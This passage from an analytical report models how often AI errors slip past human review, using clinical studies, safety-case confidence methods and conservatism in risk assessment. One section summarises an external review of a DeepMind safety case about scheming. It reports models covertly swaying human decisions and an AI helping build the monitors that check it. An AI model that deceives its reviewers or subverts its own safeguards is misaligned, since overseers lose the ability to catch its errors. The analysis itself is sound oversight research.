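The spinal X-ray study is the clearest case of successful review. Seven orthopaedists looked for fractures with the help of a real AI tool. Alone, the orthopaedists were right 79% of the time and the AI 78%, while the final decisions were right 88% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the orthopaedists were still right in 55 of 64 instances. Their unaided error rate was almost the same on images the AI got wrong (22%) as it was overall (21%), so those images were not much harder for them than the rest. Campagner and colleagues attribute the gain to this lack of correlation and to how often the orthopaedists corrected the AI's errors and the AI's advice corrected theirs.

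In this study the independence product would have been conservative. It predicts that the orthopaedists would miss 21% of the AI's errors, and they missed 14%. However, the study used only 12 images, so the AI must have been wrong about only a few. If the 64 decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 8% to 25%, but the true uncertainty is larger because many of the decisions were about the same images.

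The colorectal study was far larger, with 21 endoscopists and 504 video clips. The final decisions were again better than either party alone, at 80% correct compared with 77% for the endoscopists and 73% for the AI, even though d was 0.46. A combination can therefore be worthwhile even when the two parties' failures are strongly dependent. The lung pathology trial is another example, since AI assistance halved the pathologists' error rate from 16.8% to 8.3%.

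*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in ordinary care, which found no sign that physicians copied its conclusions. A classifier trained to identify which notes came from physicians with PreA's help did little better than chance, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between physicians with and without it. This is useful evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence about d, because physicians who adopted the chatbot's occasional errors would hardly alter the average note.

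### Losing the independent search

In most of these experiments, the reviewer answered a specific question, such as whether an image showed a fracture. Safety engineers who review an AI's list of hazards have a harder task, because they must also notice what the list omits. Siddique models this situation by assigning a value to each of the four effects described earlier.

Siddique's inputs are illustrative and do not come from measurements. An engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards, and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer starts from the AI's list, four factors multiply the chance of finding a hazard that it omits:

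- The AI's categories leave 80% of the possible hazards in view.
- Checking the AI's entries leaves 30% of the engineer's effort for independent search.
- The engineer keeps 70% of the findings that the AI did not make.
- A shorter schedule leaves 60% of the original time.

The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The engineer therefore finds only 0.10 × 0.85, or 8.6%, of the hazards that the AI missed, instead of 85%. Together they find

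0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

of all hazards, which is less than the engineer would have found alone. The implied degree of dependence is 1 minus the product of the four factors, or 0.90. This is higher than in any of the clinical studies, and it would make even high dependence too optimistic.

Most of the loss comes from the shift of effort towards checking. If none of the four influences applied, the pair would find 95% of hazards. The AI's categories reduce this to 89%, the shift of effort reduces it to 72%, and the last two influences take off another four points. The 30% used to calculate the largest drop is an assumption about how engineers divide their effort, and a study that recorded how they spend their time could test it.

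The model's more durable result is a condition for when review is worse than working without AI. With the same 85% and 65%, the pair matches the engineer alone only if the engineer retains at least 67% of their independent search, a d of at most 0.33. Four of the seven studies from Campagner and colleagues had a d of about that size or larger. The pair could also match the engineer if the AI were better. With Siddique's four factors, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards by the model's own formula. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, which does not follow from the formula.

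Siddique also compares this arrangement with one in which people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists. The figure for separate work is 88%, but it assumes three human analysts, while the 68% assumes one reviewer. With one analyst, the same formula gives 84%. That is still far above 68%, but slightly below the 85% that the engineer finds alone, because the formula includes an assumed allowance for shared blind spots. The comparison supports separate analysis if the assumed influences are anywhere near their true size, but it does not show that they are.

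### Differences from control rooms and alarms

The tenfold limit on alarm responses is based on conditions that AI review often lacks. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem and usually calls for an action the operator has practised. A wrong AI output normally looks like the others, so the reviewer must first detect the problem. A figure for the response alone leaves out detection, which is the harder part.

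Control-room operators who misread a situation may get further cues, like the alarms in the shut-down reactor that Whaley and Kelly analysed. A reviewer who accepts an AI's misreading of a contract clause may get no further cue until a client complains. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so missing cues could raise both b and d. Software is a partial exception, because a test can alert a reviewer to a fault they overlooked, provided the test does not repeat the mistake in the code.

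Volume is another difference. Pathologists in the lung trial took a median of 76 seconds per case with AI assistance. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 outputs would take about 211 hours. In the running example, the reviewer would encounter only 200 AI errors in that time. Alarm engineers can redesign a system that produces too many alarms, whereas an organisation that adopts AI to increase its output deliberately adds to the reviewer's workload.

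The experiments do not reproduce this pattern of rare errors among many correct outputs. In the language model trial, half of the recommendations contained planted errors, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Reviewers who see so many errors might become more suspicious than they would be at work. The lung pathology trial had the most realistic error rate, 2.3%, and also the highest d in the table, but most of that dependence came from difficult cases rather than inattention.

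### The objection to assuming human oversight

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises similar concerns about Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the model's developers did not intend. One premise of the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing such harm inside a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth.

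*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects first that companies' ordinary oversight has let faulty changes through even when no one was trying to hide them. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

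The second objection is that AI systems are harder to oversee than employees. They work faster and can produce more than people can realistically review. Many copies of a model also share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they can all make the same mistake. Repeated mistakes do not change the average joint failure probability, but they make failures arrive in clusters, because a model's misunderstanding can affect every document it handles that week rather than just one employee's work.

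Third, the AI may help build the safeguards meant to check it, such as monitoring software, logs or tests. A single fault could then affect both its output and the evidence reviewers rely on, so an analyst could no longer treat those tools as separate cues.

The review also cites DeepMind's own experiments, in which models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The models were trying to influence people, so these figures are not conditional miss rates for ordinary errors. But they suggest that a test with accidental or randomly planted errors could be far too optimistic if the AI might deliberately mislead its reviewer.

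DeepMind's safety case had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including the possibility that large volumes of AI-written code would weaken oversight. The external review does not measure how often human oversight fails, so it cannot supply a better value for b or d. It places the burden of proof on the developer who claims credit for oversight, who must specify who reviews what, with how much time and authority, and provide evidence that the arrangement works. That requirement is fair for any of the conventions, since b has no clear meaning until someone defines the reviewer's task.

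### How model updates date the evidence

An alarm and a valve may stay the same for years, while an AI developer can update a model between major releases. The external review warns that evaluation results for one version do not guarantee anything about the next. An update can change a, the mix of errors and how the AI presents its answers. Any of these changes can alter the conditional miss rate, even if the reviewers and b stay the same.

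Improving the model can make dependence stronger. In the earlier table of easy and hard cases, the AI made 40 errors in easy cases and 160 in hard ones, and the reviewer missed 50 of the 200. Suppose an update eliminates all the errors in easy cases and half of those in hard ones. The reviewer still misses 30% of errors in hard cases, so 24 of the remaining 80 get through. That is fewer than before, but the conditional miss rate has risen from 25% to 30%, and d from 0.17 to 0.22.

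An analyst who kept the old conditional miss rate would predict 20 missed errors instead of 24. The lung pathology trial may be an extreme case of the same effect, since the AI was nearly always right and most of its errors were in cases the pathologists also got wrong. One trial with 15 such cases cannot establish a general pattern, but it is a reason for organisations to expect that a better model's remaining errors will be harder for people to catch.

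## How much pessimism each convention adds and what it costs

How much pessimism a convention adds also depends on the two failure rates. The next table compares three cases. The first is the running example, the second has a reviewer who misses only 1% of errors, and the third pairs that reviewer with an AI that errs once in 10,000 outputs. Each cell gives the joint failures per million outputs, with the pessimism factor in brackets.

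| Convention | a = 0.02, b = 0.1 | a = 0.02, b = 0.01 | a = 0.0001, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2,000 (1) | 200 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Low dependence | 2,900 (1.45) | 1,190 (5.95) | 5.95 (5.95) |
| Moderate dependence | 4,571 (2.3) | 3,029 (15.1) | 15.1 (15.1) |
| High dependence | 11,000 (5.5) | 10,100 (50.5) | 50.5 (50.5) |
| Complete dependence | 20,000 (10) | 20,000 (100) | 100 (100) |
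| Upper Fréchet bound | 20,000 (10) | 10,000 (50) | 100 (100) |
| Tenfold cap | 2,000 (1) | 2,000 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 3,768 (1.9) | 1,171 (5.9) | 10.9 (10.9) |
| Joint floor of 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 (1) | 200 (1) | 10 (10) |

The beta factor multiplies the lower of the two rates. The floor applies here to joint failure by the AI and the reviewer. Nuclear analysts apply it to the human failure alone, which would change nothing in the table.

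At a fixed degree of dependence d, the pessimism factor is d/b + 1 − d. It does not depend on the AI error rate, so the second and third cases have the same factors at every level from low to complete dependence. The order of the other conventions varies by case. A beta of 0.1 is less pessimistic than the cap in the second case but more pessimistic in the other two, and the floor matters only in the third. In the second case, where the AI errs more often than the reviewer misses errors, even high dependence gives an estimate slightly above the Fréchet bound.

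A convention that adds a large factor is not necessarily too pessimistic. In the study of colorectal lesions, the implied d was 0.46. If d were also 0.46 for a reviewer who missed 1% of seeded errors, the true joint failure probability would be 47 times the independence product, and the fiftyfold factor for high dependence would be about right.

### What better reviewers and better models earn

Suppose an organisation trains its reviewers until they miss 1% of seeded errors instead of 10%, which moves it from the first case to the second. The estimate falls tenfold under independence, 3.2-fold with the beta factor, twofold with the Fréchet bound and 1.5-fold with moderate dependence. It falls only slightly with high dependence, and not at all with the cap or complete dependence.

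Improving the AI lowers the estimate far more. Between the second case and the third, the AI's error rate falls 200-fold. The estimate also falls 200-fold under independence, the cap and every level of dependence, about 100-fold under the Fréchet bound and the beta factor, and 20-fold under the floor.

An organisation that follows these conventions therefore has more reason to spend money on the model than on its reviewers. That is sensible if the model and reviewers share blind spots, because practice on seeded errors may not help reviewers see them, but it misdirects money if they share few. Evidence that justified assuming moderate instead of high dependence would also cut the estimate, by 2.4-fold in the first case and 3.3-fold in the second, where the reviewers are better.

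### How cautious assumptions accumulate

The table treats a and b as known, but in practice an organisation estimates both from samples. A cautious analyst may replace each estimate with its upper confidence limit before applying a convention, and the safety margins then multiply. *The Perils of Prudence*, by Nichols and Zeckhauser, describes this effect in US cancer regulation. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors use twice the expected value of each, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

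*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that multiplying upper percentiles of several inputs gives a more extreme percentile of their product than the analyst chose for each input. If two independent inputs are equally uncertain and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the logarithm of each input's 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Multiplying the two percentiles adds their logarithms, which doubles this margin, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2. The product of the two percentiles is therefore 1.645 × √2 = 2.33 standard deviations above the median, which is the 99th percentile. With five such inputs, it is the 99.99th.

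*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) divides the stacked estimate by the value at the intended percentile, and finds that the resulting overestimate is dramatic in some cases and slight in others. It is slight in the running example, where an audit finds 20 AI errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer misses 20 of 200 seeded errors. The one-sided 95% upper limits are about 0.029 for the AI's error rate, a, and 0.142 for the reviewer's miss rate, b. Multiplying these limits gives 0.0041, which is about a quarter higher than the 95% limit for the product itself, about 0.0033.

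Small samples can add more pessimism than unknown dependence. By Srivastava's figures, 299 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.01, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.001. Suppose the true rates are those of the third case, but a team has checked only 299 outputs and 29 seeded errors, with no failures in either test. The 95% upper limits on the two rates are 0.01 and 0.1, so the Fréchet bound is 0.01, which is 10,000 times the independence product of the true rates. The small samples contribute a factor of 1,000 and the unknown dependence a factor of ten. Checking 2,995 outputs without finding an error would lower the bound tenfold, even with no new evidence about dependence.

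Stacked limits can also give less confidence than they appear to. Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the analyst can be only 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident in both, the analyst needs a 97.5% limit for each.

### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

Doubts also accumulate across the steps of a safety argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out serious cyberattacks. The claim in this part was that within seven days the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. It rested on three pieces of evidence and four assumptions.

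Multiplying illustrative probabilities for these seven components gave a confidence of about 0.2. The sum of doubts, which subtracts the doubt about each component from 1 and counts a negative result as zero, gave zero. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, either calculation requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult to achieve. Adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse.

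Complete safety cases are much larger. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) examined six published examples and counted an average of 370 elements in each, including 110 pieces of evidence. If every piece of evidence deserved 99.3% confidence and nothing else was in doubt, the sum of doubts would give an overall confidence of 23%, and the product of the confidences would give 46%. Reaching 95% with the sum of doubts would require 99.95% confidence in each piece.

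Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they write that with both, confidence in the main claim is "always very low". However, they defend the product for the cyberattack example. Detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the model happen in sequence, and the probability for each step already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 to get 0.22 is therefore exact, and the result is low because the steps are weak.

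Pessimism about dependence explains little of these results. The sum of doubts gives the lower Fréchet bound on the probability that several claims are all true. It doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption. As with the care-home robot, dependence makes little difference when every claim must be true.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of three claims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. If all three must be true, adding the doubts gives a combined confidence of 0.55, while multiplying the confidences gives 0.61. If each claim separately supports the same conclusion, the remaining doubt is 0.1 when the weaker claims add nothing to the strongest and 0.003 when the doubts are independent, a 33-fold difference. Human review of AI output resembles the second arrangement, so the results for frontier safety cases do not show that conventions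 for dependence are too pessimistic for such review.

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method can also be too pessimistic. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and automated code analysis gives 90%, so together they give 99.5% if their doubts are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. But if the code analysis added nothing, testing would still support the claim at 95%, so an average of the two possibilities, weighted 90% and 10%, would be about 99%.

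Numbers of this kind may be more useful for finding weak points than for making the final decision. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case tried to measure how strongly its evidence supported its claims. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the exercise was valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence closely, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

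### The break-even degree of dependence

Dividing the highest tolerable joint failure probability, T, by the AI error rate gives the critical conditional miss rate. An analyst can turn this into a limit on dependence. The safety claim holds as long as d does not exceed

(T/a − b) / (1 − b)

In the running example with T = 0.005, the limit is (0.25 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.17. The claim holds under moderate dependence, where the joint failure probability is 0.0046, but fails under high dependence, where it is 0.011. A negative limit means the claim fails even under independence.

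The next table keeps T at 0.005 and varies the two rates. Its last row uses the upper confidence limits from the audit of 1,000 outputs.

| AI error rate | Reviewer miss rate | Break-even d | Highest level of dependence that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.17 | Moderate |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | Moderate |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.44 | Moderate |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | Complete |
| 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.04 | Zero |

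Halving the AI's error rate allows the argument to hold at much higher dependence than a tenfold improvement in the reviewer does. Using confidence limits to account for sampling uncertainty removes most of this margin, and the argument then fails even when dependence is low. An audit ten times as large, with the same error rates, would raise the break-even dependence back to about 0.12.

Errors that the reviewer introduces also count against T. A reviewer who spoils one correct output in 1,000 adds 0.00098 to the final error probability. That leaves 0.0040 for joint failures, so the break-even value falls from 0.17 to 0.11 and moderate dependence no longer passes.

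Under Eslamimehr's condition for layered safeguards, the same tolerance limits how often a shared event can occur. If γ is the probability of an event that makes both parties fail, and they otherwise fail independently at rates of 0.02 and 0.1, then γ + (1 − γ) × 0.002 must not exceed 0.005, so the shared event can affect at most about 30 outputs in 10,000. An expense department may find it easier to judge how often an ambiguous clause comes up than how dependent the two parties' failures are.

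None of these calculations shows that the actual dependence is below the limit. Campagner and colleagues' counts and the lung pathology trial gave full comparisons for eight clinical studies, and only two of those studies had an implied d below 0.17.

### When pessimism causes harm

Overestimating joint failure can lead an organisation to reject a system that would reduce errors. Suppose a firm's current process, without AI, lets errors through in 1% of documents, and AI with human review would let them through in 0.5%. An analyst who assumes complete dependence estimates 2% for the new system and rejects it. The firm then continues to let errors through in 50 more documents per 10,000 than it would have with the new system.

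Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to the harm from drugs it approves, compared with the harm from withholding good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that regulators often leave the risks of existing products unassessed while applying cautious assumptions to the replacements. A firm can avoid that imbalance by applying the same convention to its current process and the proposed replacement, since two people who check each other's work may also share blind spots.

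A firm may also add the same margin twice, once by choosing a strict T and again by inflating the estimate it compares with T. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this when it sets an acceptable risk for polluted sites and then issues assessment guidelines that lead to much stricter clean-ups than that risk requires.

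Uneven pessimism can also direct effort to the wrong risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine that chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B. If assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may restrict B, the safer chemical.

The conventions for dependence can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose one team's AI errs in 2% of outputs and its reviewers miss 1% of seeded errors, while a second team's AI errs in 1% and its reviewers miss 10%. Under independence, the first team lets through 2 errors in 10,000 outputs and the second lets through 10. Under complete dependence, the figures are 200 and 100, so the first team looks worse. If d is the same for both teams, the independent ranking is right only when d is below about 0.07. Seven of the eight clinical studies had a higher value, and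 for teams like those the ranking under complete dependence would be correct.

### Weighing pessimism against unearned credit

Nichols and Zeckhauser would replace worst-case estimates with expected values, which weight each possibility by its probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula of this type for a safety argument that may be wrong:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

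where P is the probability that the argument is right. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the AI and the reviewer fail independently, and assumes complete dependence otherwise. In the running example, the expected joint failure probability is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0038. This is exactly the result for d = 0.1, so an analyst can read d as the probability of complete dependence.

For a reviewer who misses 1% of errors, the same weights give 0.0022, about eleven times the independence product. More than 90% of the expected errors come from the possibility the analyst considers unlikely. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, Finkel defends cautious estimates on similar grounds. Radon, a radioactive gas, averaged about 10 picocuries per litre in a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, although only a fifth of the homes exceeded that level. A few very high values can dominate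 an average, so an estimate that is probably too high may still be close to the expected value.

Finkel also points out that critics count the cautious assumptions in an assessment but overlook the risks it omits. In AI review, those risks include errors that the reviewer introduces. Some members of a National Academies committee proposed that the EPA give scientific plausibility and caution equal weight when judging its default assumptions. By those standards, assuming independence is not cautious enough when a reviewer reads the AI's answer first, and assuming complete dependence is implausible when records show that the reviewer regularly catches the AI's mistakes.

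Too much optimism can be harder to notice than too much caution. If an analyst assumes independence in the running example but d is 0.46, about 103 errors get through in 10,000 outputs instead of the expected 20. The reviewer missed the extra 83, so the organisation's records will not show them unless someone audits the output or a client complains. By contrast, a system rejected out of excessive caution usually has a sponsor who can challenge the decision.

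Suppose each AI output saves a firm $10 and each undetected error costs it $2,000. The firm breaks even at a joint failure probability of 10/2,000, or 0.005. If the failures are independent, the firm gains $6 per output by using the system and forgoes that amount by refusing to use it. If dependence is complete, the firm loses $30 per output by using the system. The expected gain from using it is positive only if the probability of complete dependence is below one in six, or about 0.17, which is also the break-even degree of dependence.

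This calculation assumes that the costs of errors add up, which may not be true if a single error could ruin the firm or kill someone. Nichols and Zeckhauser would account for that in the value placed on the outcome, not in its probability. If each undetected error cost $20,000, the tolerable joint failure probability would be 0.0005. The system in the running example would exceed that limit even if the human and AI failed independently.
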